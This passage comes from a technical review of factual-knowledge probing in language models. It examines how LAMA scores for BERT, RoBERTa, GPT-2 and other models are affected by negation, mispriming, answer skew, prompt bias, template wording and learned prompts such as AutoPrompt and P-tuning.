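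This test reveals little about which facts a model has stored. Almost any city correctly completes "Dante was not born in ___", so completing it requires no particular fact. A model that ignores "not" may well have stored the link between Dante and Florence, and would answer "Florence" with or without the negation. The failures do support Kassner and Schütze's narrower conclusion that the models mostly choose words that tend to occur with the subject. There are exceptions, such as BERT-large correctly completing "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari".

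One possible explanation is that negated sentences are rare in training text. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the 200 invented subjects, they held back either the positive or the negative sentences. The model learned about 90% of the training sentences but only 20% of those held back, although it could in principle have inferred them from their opposites. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified all the test sentences correctly. Pretraining on balanced text alone was therefore not enough to teach the model negation, at least at this very small scale.

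Their other experiment puts a misleading word before the statement. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large ranks "talk" first, at 82%, and "fly" falls to 8%. Kassner and Schütze call this mispriming, after the psychological technique of priming, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only facts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its score before mispriming was 100%. The table shows how many percentage points it lost on T-REx:

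| Text before "Munich is located in ___" | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 12.7 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| The answer to another fact in the relation ("Somalia?") | 20.6 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 30.1 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 28.1 | 41.2 | 43.9 |

On Google-RE's birthplace statements, placing a highly ranked wrong answer before the statement lowered BERT-large's score by 99.5 points. For example, the model gave Moscow a 30% probability as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, with Kiev second at 20%. Adding "Kiev?" before the statement raised Kiev's probability to almost 100%.

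Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may be matching the context against similar sentences rather than recalling facts. Another possible explanation is that BERT had stored the facts but gave more weight to the words in the prompt. The same tendency helps when the context is correct, as when BERT-large could give birth dates once the prompt included the Wikipedia passage. The differences between types of relation fit the second explanation. In the hardest condition without neutral sentences, BERT-large kept about 70% of its correct answers on one-to-one relations, where guessing helps least, compared with about 40% on the others.

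Mispriming doesn't bear on the gap between masked and causal models, because Kassner and Schütze applied it only to BERT-large.

### Skewed answers

T-REx includes a relation that links places to continents, and in 72% of its facts the answer is Antarctica. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, trace this to random sampling. Wikidata has entries for many small Antarctic islands, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, so a random sample includes many of them too. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72% on this relation without knowing where any of the places are.

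This unevenness is called answer skew, and it is why the frequency baseline reaches 22% on T-REx as a whole. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a test set without this skew. It has the same 41 relations as T-REx and about 70,000 facts. For each relation, they took a large sample from Wikidata, grouped the facts by answer and found the median group size. They randomly cut larger groups down to that size and deleted smaller ones, so every remaining answer occurs equally often.

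| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that share the relation's most common answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Share of BERT-large's predictions that are its favourite answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| BERT-large, P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, P@1 | 23.7 | 13.6 |

BERT-large's predictions have similar distributions on the two sets, even though the correct answers are distributed very differently. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its predictions on the two sets is above 0.8. It gives the same few answers whether or not they are common in the test set, and its score falls by nearly half when they aren't.

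Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's good results came mainly from a match between the templates and the skew in LAMA's answers. Their figures also support a more favourable reading. BERT-large beats the frequency baseline by about 8 points on LAMA and about 15 on WIKI-UNI, where its score is almost ten times the baseline's. A preference for common answers can't explain these correct answers on WIKI-UNI, though some may come from names that hint at the answer, since WIKI-UNI doesn't filter them out.

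The two sets also contain different facts, so part of BERT-large's drop may be due to more obscure subjects, in addition to the loss of easy guesses. Wiland and colleagues also point out that seven of the 41 relations account for over half of WIKI-UNI's facts. This imbalance has little effect on the scores in the table, which are averages over relations. Their benchmark, BEAR, balances both the answers and the relations.

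Cao and colleagues tested only masked models and left GPT-2 to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether skew helped BERT more than Transformer-XL. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large both scored lower in the experiment, but BERT-large's score fell more, which cut its lead from 6.7 points to 2.9. Skew can therefore affect the differences between models as well as their scores.

### What a template predicts without a subject

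Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the answer to find out why BERT predicts some answers so often. Given "___ was born in ___", the model can only use the template, so its probabilities for the second blank show which answers the template itself makes likely, an effect called prompt bias. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT-large's predictions for WIKI-UNI statements that included the subject.

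Because of prompt bias, a template with the wrong meaning can score higher than one with the right meaning. On questions about where people had worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. The second template biases predictions toward cities that happen to be common answers in the test.

However, a correlation between two distributions doesn't show how many individual answers depend on the subject. BERT could give many people the right birthplaces and still produce a distribution that resembles the one it produces from the template alone. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on the score more directly. Their baseline gave the same answer for every subject in a relation, namely the one BERT-base ranked first when the template had no subject. With LAMA's own templates, this baseline scored 5.2% on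 T-REx, compared with 37.1% when BERT-base received the subjects. On WIKI-UNI, the scores were 1.1% and 20.0%.

Most of BERT-base's correct answers therefore depend on something in the subject, which counts against the claim that templates explain most of its success. But the model could be using very general information about the subject. For example, recognising only that "Umber Island" is an island may be enough to make "Antarctica" a likely answer. A test that hides the whole subject misses such guesses, so 5.2% probably underestimates how much guessing contributes. The estimate also depends on the prompt, and reached 16.5% with prompts optimised on training facts.

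Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They ran the model once with the subject and once without it, and subtracted the internal vector at the blank in the second run from the one in the first. The model converted the difference into a prediction. BERT-base had completed the statement about the religion of Albanians with "Christian", a word it gave a 90% probability when it saw only the template. After the subtraction, it predicted "Muslim", the expected answer.

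The following scores are P@1 before and after this correction, with LAMA's templates:

| | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (T-REx) | 38.7 → 32.2 | 36.4 → 30.7 | 51.9 → 48.4 |
| LAMA-UHN | 30.0 → 23.0 | 28.3 → 22.0 | 46.7 → 43.5 |
| WIKI-UNI | 22.6 → 26.1 | 20.1 → 24.0 | 27.5 → 31.9 |

The scores are higher than in the earlier tables because Xu and colleagues let the models choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. The correction lowers every score on the two skewed sets and raises every score on the even one. One would expect this if prompt bias adds lucky guesses on skewed sets and causes errors on even ones. Xu and colleagues take the corrected scores as evidence that language models could still serve as knowledge bases if the bias is corrected.

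Prompt bias and skew also affect Llama 2 7B, a causal model from 2023. It lost fewer points than BERT-large on LAMA-UHN but more on WIKI-UNI, where its lead over BERT-large shrank from 13 points to 5. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because Llama 2 7B has about twenty times as many parameters. Xu and colleagues also tested it differently, rewording some templates to put the blank at the end and allowing answers of several tokens.

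### Whether a good guess counts as knowledge

A defender of LAMA could reply that BERT had to learn from text that Jean is a French name, so a correct guess based on the name also draws on learned information. This is a fair point under Petroni and colleagues' behavioural definition of knowing a fact. Such guesses are also useful, since a model that has never encountered a particular French actor will do better by guessing his language from his name than by choosing one at random.

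A guess based on a name gives the same answer for everyone with a similar name. It fails for people with misleading names, such as Daniel Ceccaldi, for whom a knowledge base is most useful. A LAMA score doesn't distinguish guessing from names from knowing facts about the subject. BERT-base scored 29.2% with names and 29.1% with article vectors in their place, but the two versions were 8 points apart on LAMA-UHN. When Poerner and colleagues supplied both the name and the vector, BERT-base reached 36.2% on all facts and 31.1% on LAMA-UHN, so the name and the identity of the subject carry partly different information.

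Tests with invented people separate knowledge from surface cues more clearly, since there are no facts about them to store. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, generated names, checked that none matched a Wikidata entry, and inserted them into templates for GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the statement. GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that the invented Serok Nuvrome was a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name. It also confidently predicted Canada for Balo Windhair, an answer the template favours whatever the subject. Consistent answers across paraphrases therefore don't prove that a model has stored a fact.

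Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as examples of recall. For 510 of them, the model could have guessed the correct answer from a cue in the prompt: the template in 335 cases, a person's name in 155 and both in 20. It may still have recalled some of these facts. Only about 478 of the 1,209 had no such cue and concerned subjects popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised them. The problem therefore extends to causal models, and correct answers from GPT-2 need the same scrutiny as those from BERT.

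Saynova and colleagues compared how guessing and recalling work inside a model. They added noise to the subject's representation, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the original answer. For well-known facts without obvious cues, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where earlier research had located the recall of facts. For confident answers about invented subjects, no single position was decisive. A small classifier trained on such measurements distinguished recall, guesses from cues, unconfident guesses and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

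This is evidence against treating a good guess as equivalent to a stored fact. However, all the guesses from cues concern invented subjects and all the recalled facts concern popular ones, so some of the difference may come from how familiar the names are. It is also puzzling that blocking the final position's access to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of name-based answers only slightly, since those answers should depend on the name. Saynova and colleagues leave a fuller explanation, and the same analysis of models like BERT, to future work.

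## How the wording of the statement and the place of the blank change the score

Apart from surface cues, a LAMA score depends on the wording of the template. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, tried four wordings of a single relation, which links a place to its country, on BERT-base:

| Template | P@1 |
|---|---|
| [X] is located in [Y]. (LAMA's own) | 31.3 |
| [X] is located in which country or state? [Y]. | 19.8 |
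| [X] is located in which country? [Y]. | 31.4 |
| [X] is located in which country? In [Y]. | 51.1 |

Adding "In" before the blank raises the score by almost 20 points, more than BERT-large's 14-point lead over Transformer-XL on T-REx as a whole.

LAMA's template for countries, "[X] is located in [Y]", doesn't specify that the answer should be a country. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) lists the same sentence as LAMA's template for continents, so the correct answer to "Paris is located in ___" is "France" in one part of the test and "Europe" in another. Yet mentioning the country hardly changes the score unless "In" is added too. This is probably because BERT predicts the start of a new sentence after the question mark, and a bare country name is an unusual way to start one.

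### Searching for better templates

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how much higher BERT would score with better templates, and collected candidates in two ways:

- Mining starts from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact. The words between the two become a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in [Y]". In "The capital of France is Paris", the important word comes before both names. A parser therefore traces the grammatical connection between them, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]".
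- Paraphrasing translates a template into German and back. Seven German versions with seven English versions each make 49 candidates, which Jiang and colleagues ranked by the probability of the round trip.

They kept up to 40 templates of each kind and tried them on separate training facts, about 950 per relation. They then either used the best template alone or combined several. The combined score of a candidate answer y is a weighted sum:

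score(y) = Σᵢ weightᵢ × log p(y | subject, templateᵢ)

The weights for each relation add up to 1, and Jiang and colleagues fitted them to the training facts. Because the formula adds log probabilities, an answer scores badly overall if one heavily weighted template gives it a very low probability.

The table shows the best result of each kind on T-REx. The scores in the lower two rows weight each distinct answer equally within its relation, which removes most of the advantage of guessing common answers.

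| | LAMA's template | Best single template | Weighted combination | Correct with any template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 56.1 |
| BERT-base, answers weighted equally | 22.8 | 22.8 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| BERT-large, answers weighted equally | 25.7 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 42.2 |

The combination adds 11.6 points to BERT-large's ordinary score but only 5.0 when all answers count equally. With that equal weighting, BERT-base no longer gains anything from the best single template. Much of the improvement therefore comes from answers that are common in the test, as one would expect if the search partly selects templates that favour those answers. The last column does not measure stored facts either, because dozens of attempts at each blank give a model many chances to be right by luck.

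Replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]" raised the score for religion by 60 points, the largest gain for any single relation. Adolphs and colleagues found that LAMA's answers are nouns such as "Christianity" and "Islam", but its template needs an adjective, so BERT could identify the right religion and still be marked wrong. This change alone raises the average over 41 relations by about 1.5 points.

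Changing a single word also produced large gains. Replacing "plays in [Y] position" with "plays at [Y] position" added 23.2 points for athletes' positions, and replacing "created in" with "made in" added 10.8 points for countries of origin.

Some of the new templates strongly hint at an answer. In the combination for religion, 19% of the weight went to "[Y] tirthankara [X]". A tirthankara is a Jain spiritual teacher, so this template suggests Jainism whatever the subject.

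Better templates can also change the gap between two models. ERNIE, a version of BERT with added information about entities, led BERT-base by 1.0 point with LAMA's templates (32.1 to 31.1) and by 4.2 points with the best combination of templates for each model (43.8 to 39.6). Both are masked models, so the comparison is not direct evidence about causal ones. AutoPrompt and P-tuning later optimised the prompts directly instead of collecting templates.

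### Whether paraphrases get the same answer

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether masked models give the same answer when the statement is reworded. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 of the T-REx relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. They started with LAMA's templates and those paraphrases by Jiang and colleagues that were correct, then added more from Wikipedia and their own knowledge of English. Graduate students checked 156 paraphrases and agreed that 95.5% had the same meaning as LAMA's template.

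Consistency is the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same first choice, right or wrong. With n templates there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If a model answers "Amsterdam" with five of eight templates and "Paris" with the other three, 10 + 3 = 13 of the 28 pairs agree, so its consistency is 46%. Elazar and colleagues computed consistency for the 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct object, and let the models choose only from the objects that occur in each relation.

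| | Correct with LAMA's template | Consistency | Correct with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

On the strictest measure, which counts a fact only if the model gets it right with every template, BERT-large scores 29.5%. That is only about 6 points above a baseline that ignores the subject, and both versions of RoBERTa score below the baseline. On the most generous measure, which counts a fact if the model gets it right with at least one template, BERT-large scores 65.7%. The strict measure can miss a stored fact because of one awkward template, and the generous one can count a lucky guess, so the share of facts BERT-large has stored presumably lies between the two scores.

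Some of the disagreement is due to loose paraphrases. For the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but completed "is native to ___" with "Madagascar", and writers often use "native to" for plants and animals. Loose paraphrases can't explain all of the disagreement, because BERT-large's answers agreed just 78.7% of the time even when two templates shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

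BERT again did better than RoBERTa. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this is because Wikipedia makes up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's. This fits another of their results, in which a RoBERTa-base model trained on about a billion tokens of Wikipedia and books got 38.0% right with LAMA's templates, nearly matching the released RoBERTa-base, which was trained on far more text.

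BERT-base became more consistent after further training on three relations, with a penalty whenever two paraphrases led to different probabilities. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%.

### Worked examples in the prompt

People often clear up an ambiguous request with an example. "Who does Neuer play for?" could refer to the goalkeeper's club or his country, but after "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" it clearly refers to his country. Adolphs and colleagues introduce their method with this question, but their LAMA tests used only cloze statements. They placed up to ten completed statements from the same relation before the one with the blank, choosing them either at random or because BERT represents their subjects similarly to the subject in the test.

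| BERT-large, P@1 | No examples | Ten random examples | Ten similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 74.5 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 34.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 24.8 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 32.5 | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Given ten similar examples, BERT-large slightly outscores the best combination of templates from Jiang and colleagues, and it does so in a single run. Adolphs and colleagues conclude that language models contain more knowledge than researchers had assumed. Examples help with ambiguous templates and show whether the answer should be "Islam" or "Islamic".

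But examples also put possible answers into the prompt, and the mispriming experiments showed that BERT tends to repeat words from its context. Given only "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large ranked "farmer" first, with a probability of 3.9%. When the example "Nantmor is a village" came before the statement, it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. This answer is correct, but the model could have copied it from the example. The score on the relation between places and continents rose by 47.8 points with a single example. Since the answer to 72% of the facts in this relation is "Antarctica", an example chosen at random will usually contain that word.

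In one-to-one relations, no two subjects share an answer, so copying the answer from an example is always wrong. Examples lowered the score on these relations by 6 to 7 points. This suggests to me that a good part of the gain on other relations comes from copying answers or learning which ones are common, though the one-to-one templates also had little ambiguity for the examples to remove.

### Templates and sentences from Wikipedia

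LAMA's templates are short and repetitive, unlike most of the text that models learn from. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) compares such templates with Wikipedia sentences that express the same facts. The researchers tested 16 masked models, each of which ranked all the entities in a dataset, including names several tokens long. On average, the models got 11% of the T-REx facts right with templates and 21% with Wikipedia sentences. On Google-RE, the averages were 2.5% and 9.4%.

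BERT-large scored 30% on T-REx with templates. With Wikipedia sentences, it scored 72% according to the paper's text but 56% according to its results table. The improvement is large either way, at 42 points (the figure in the abstract) or 26.

The models may have got some of those facts right only because a Wikipedia sentence can contain clues that a template lacks. The template for one birth date is "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", while the Wikipedia sentence continues after the blank with "in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter". Most of the models had also trained on Wikipedia or on text that includes it, so they may have been completing a memorized sentence.

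The ranking of the models also changed. On T-REx, RoBERTa-large came seventh with Wikipedia sentences and twelfth with templates. On Google-RE, RoBERTa-base rose from twelfth with Wikipedia sentences to seventh with templates. BERT-large came first in all four tests, so its advantage over the other masked models doesn't depend on which wording is used.

### What a causal model receives

Any model can do badly because of an unfamiliar wording, but only causal models also lose the words after the blank. Most of LAMA's T-REx templates end with the blank, but at least five don't:

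| Before the blank (both kinds of model) | After the blank (masked models only) |
|---|---|
| Barack Obama is a | by profession. |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the | political party. |
| [X] is affiliated with the | religion. |
| [X] plays | music. |
| [X] plays in | position. |

A masked model receives the whole statement "Barack Obama is a ___ by profession", and the last two words show that the blank is an occupation. A causal model receives only "Barack Obama is a", which could continue equally well with "Democrat", "Christian" or "former", none of which is a profession. Similarly, "Gordon Scholes is a member of the" could reasonably continue with "Australian" or "House", because Scholes sat in the Australian parliament. BERT-large's first choice, "Labour", was at least the name of a party, but BERT-large also received the rest of the template, which showed that the blank was a party.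 A causal model may well have stored Obama's profession and Scholes's party and still fail both statements, because the words before the blank don't specify a profession or a party.

Each relation counts for 1/41 of the overall T-REx score. If a causal model lost 30 points on each of these five relations because of the missing words, its overall score would fall by 5 × 30 / 41, or about 3.7 points. That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the 14-point gap between Transformer-XL and BERT-large.

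Researchers usually leave out statements that don't end with the blank. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), for example, drops all such templates from Jiang and colleagues, including "Geoffrey Hinton was ___ profession", because models like GPT can't easily use them. This treats causal models more fairly but changes which facts and wordings the test covers. Another option is to rewrite the template so that the blank comes last, as in "The profession of Barack Obama is ___". But this also changes the wording, and a one-word difference moved BERT-base's score by 20 points on the country relation.

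### Toolformer's version of LAMA

The best-known LAMA scores for larger causal models come from *Toolformer* (2023), a paper about training a language model to use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. It tests only the statements that end with the blank. The model writes a continuation, which counts as correct if the expected word is among the first five. This leeway is there because the model isn't told to answer in one word. If it continues "Dante was born in" with "the city of Florence", the answer passes because "Florence" is the fourth word.

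| | SQuAD | Google-RE | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 17.8 | 4.9 | 31.9 |
| OPT (66 billion parameters) | 21.6 | 2.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 26.8 | 7.0 | 39.8 |

All three models are now long out of date. Toolformer itself, which is GPT-J with further training, scored 53.5% on T-REx, but it called a separate question-answering system in 98.1% of cases across the three sets, so its score doesn't show what the model had stored.

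It is tempting to compare these figures with the 32.3% that BERT-large scored on T-REx in 2019 and conclude that GPT-3 had overtaken it while GPT-J had merely caught up. The two tests are too different for that:

- The facts are different, because *Toolformer* leaves out the statements in which words follow the blank.
- The five-word rule gives a causal model several chances to produce the expected word, whereas BERT had to rank it first for a single position.
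- GPT-3 could write anything, whereas BERT chose from about 21,000 tokens. This makes the test harder for GPT-3.
- The statements themselves may differ. *Toolformer* describes LAMA's statements as taken directly from Wikipedia, which suggests that it used the supporting sentences for at least some facts instead of the templates. For BERT-large, that change alone was worth at least 26 points in the experiment by Shaier and colleagues.

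Some of these differences favour GPT-3 and others favour BERT, and the published scores aren't enough to work out the net effect. Comparisons within the table are safer because all three models were given the same test. OPT has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-J but scored slightly lower on T-REx and Google-RE, so more parameters don't guarantee a higher score.

### Wording and newer models

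Recent models still give different answers when a question is reworded, though their average scores are fairly stable. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues had 13 causal models answer paraphrased questions. They removed near-copies and used two automatic checks to make sure the meaning stayed the same. They also had the models answer deterministically, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

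On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Its grade changed with the wording on 29.7% of the questions, but the average barely moved because gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others. The 29.7% includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer. A few of the paraphrases were probably faulty, since human annotators agreed with the checks on 92–98% of them. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

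*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in multiple-choice tests, where models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions when these were paraphrased.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring (LAMA's scoring is of this kind). They varied only the instructions around a question. When they scored Gemma 2 on a science test by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over 12 versions of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

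Rigid scoring doesn't explain all of the variation. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions led to a different verdict. On SimpleQA the share was only 12%, well below the figure from Faghih and colleagues, as one might expect when the question itself stays the same.

The wording of the answer matters too. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained causal models from scratch on the same text in English and in Spanish translation, so that they would learn the same facts. On a multiple-choice science test in each model's own language, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Janeiro and colleagues then added five phrasings of every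 option and counted only the most probable phrasing of each. This reduced gaps of more than 2 points to less than 1.

They repeated the comparison within English, using a model trained on text that had been translated into Spanish and back, and again found a gap that shrank with the extra phrasings. The translations may have lost some facts, so the models may not have learned exactly the same ones. Still, the scores of two models with the same training objective and the same content in their training text can differ by several points because the test's wording is closer to the text one of them was trained on. BERT and Transformer-XL differed in both objective and content, and LAMA tested them with one template per relation and accepted one form of each answer.

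## Learned prompts: GPT-2 and BERT compared again

A template can suit one model better than another, so a fairer comparison would give each model the prompt that works best for it. Researchers attempt this with learned prompts, which a program optimises for one model and one relation, using known facts as training examples and leaving the model itself unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 this way in 2021. The largest GPT-2 matched BERT-large, but a GPT-2 of BERT-large's size trailed it by 8 points. These scores are harder to interpret as a measure of stored facts, because optimising a prompt on known facts can also build common answers into it.

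### AutoPrompt: words chosen by gradient

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, had a program choose the words of the prompt. Each prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. All facts in a relation share the same trigger tokens, which start out as mask symbols. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It runs the model on a batch of training facts and computes the gradient for one trigger token. The gradient measures how the log-probability of the correct answers would respond to a small change in each number of that token's input vector.
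2. It uses the gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the log-probability would rise if that token took the trigger's place.
3. It tries the most promising tokens on a second batch of facts and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

If e(w) is the input vector of token w, the estimate in the second step is

change ≈ [e(new) − e(current)] · ∇ log p(correct answer | prompt)

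The term with e(current) is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates takes only one dot product each, which is much less computation than running the model once for every token in the vocabulary. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large change, so the third step tests the candidates directly.

For each relation, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 training facts from T-REx and Wikidata, none of them in LAMA's test set. They used 80% to search for prompts and the rest to pick the best prompt found. To keep answers out of the prompts, they barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts.

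The resulting prompts are rarely grammatical. For athletes' positions, the program produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]", which contains some words about sport. On T-REx, such prompts raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 43.3%. RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on the facts that suited both vocabularies, 40.0% against 45.2%. Shin and colleagues note that the method would also work for causal models if the blank came last, but they tested only masked ones.

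### P-tuning: vectors in place of words

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector before processing it. In BERT-base, a vector has 768 numbers, and the real tokens occupy only about 30,000 points in that space. P-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets the prompt use any point. It places trainable vectors, written here as v, around the subject and the blank:

| Kind of model | Layout |
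|---|---|
| Masked | v v v [X] v v v [Y] v v v |
| Causal | v v v [X] v v v [Y] |

The model processes each training fact in this layout and assigns a probability to the correct answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise that probability, while the model's parameters stay fixed. During training, a small extra network generates the vectors so that they develop together. After training, the experimenter keeps the vectors and discards this network.

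A causal model gets six learned vectors and a masked model gets nine, because a causal model could not use vectors after the blank. But the blank now comes last in the causal model's prompt for every relation, so the model no longer loses any words after it.

Liu and colleagues trained on the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected. They say the answers in this training set are distributed slightly differently from those in the test set. The two distributions are still similar, which matters later in this report.

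### The comparison on 29,000 facts

BERT and GPT-2 divide text into different tokens, so Liu and colleagues kept the roughly 29,000 T-REx facts whose answers are single tokens for both. They tested each model with LAMA's manual prompts and with P-tuning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned most of the models on the training facts, giving them only the subject as input. MegatronLM, a causal model with 11 billion parameters, was too large for them to fine-tune. All of these models are now long superseded. The scores are P@1 in per cent:

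| Model | Kind | Parameters | Manual prompt | Fine-tuning | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked | 109 million | 31.7 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 33.5 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 125 million | 18.4 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 22.1 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | Causal | 345 million | 20.3 | 41.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal | 1.5 billion | 22.8 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
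| MegatronLM | Causal | 11 billion | 23.1 | – | 64.2 |

P-tuning improves every model by at least 20 points, but it changes the gaps between them in different ways. The next table subtracts the causal model's score from the masked model's, so a negative number means that the causal model leads:

| Comparison | Manual prompt | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large and GPT-2 medium | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium | 1.8 | 7.0 |
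| BERT-large and GPT-2 XL | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 XL | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| BERT-large and MegatronLM | 10.4 | −9.6 |

After P-tuning, the masked models keep a clear lead over causal models of equal size. GPT-2 medium, the only causal model in the table of about BERT-large's size, trails BERT-large by 8.1 points. It also trails BERT-base, which has less than a third as many parameters, by 5.8. P-tuning widens its deficit against RoBERTa-large from 1.8 points to 7.0. GPT-2 XL catches up with BERT-large, but it has more than four times as many parameters. MegatronLM, which overtakes BERT-large, has more than thirty times as many.

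Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT models can match or beat BERT models of similar size comes from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. When they trained the prompt and the model together, GPT-2 medium averaged 75.6 there and BERT-large averaged 74.6.

Manual prompts also hid the effect of size among the causal models. MegatronLM is thirty times larger than GPT-2 medium, but it scores only 2.8 points higher with manual prompts, compared with 17.7 points higher with P-tuning. Someone using only LAMA's templates might have concluded that the larger model had learned hardly any more facts.

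### RoBERTa and the 2019 gap

With manual prompts, RoBERTa-large scores 11.4 points below BERT-large, although both are masked models of about the same size. The gap between BERT-large and GPT-2 medium is only a little larger, at 13.2 points, and GPT-2 XL and MegatronLM score slightly above RoBERTa-large. In these results, BERT leads all the other models, both masked and causal, so masked training alone can't explain its lead.

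This argument depends on RoBERTa's score, which varies a lot between experiments. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, tested 15 models on 25,358 T-REx facts, with 11,511 permitted answers. They also used OptiPrompt, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) had introduced in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. OptiPrompt is much like P-tuning but without the extra network.

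| Model | Manual prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 18.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 15.4 | 47.8 |

Here RoBERTa-large is only 4 points behind BERT-large with manual prompts and 18 points ahead of GPT-2 medium, so the scores do separate masked from causal models. The difference between the two experiments may come from the permitted answers or from how the software handles RoBERTa's tokens. RoBERTa-base's scores differ even more between papers. With prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected, it scored 32.8% in this experiment, but 1.2% in *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021), which used a mixture of mined prompts from the same collection. A score of 1.2% looks more like a technical mismatch than a lack of knowledge, which suggests that such details matter. RoBERTa's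 result in the table from Liu and colleagues is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that masked training explains the 2019 gap.

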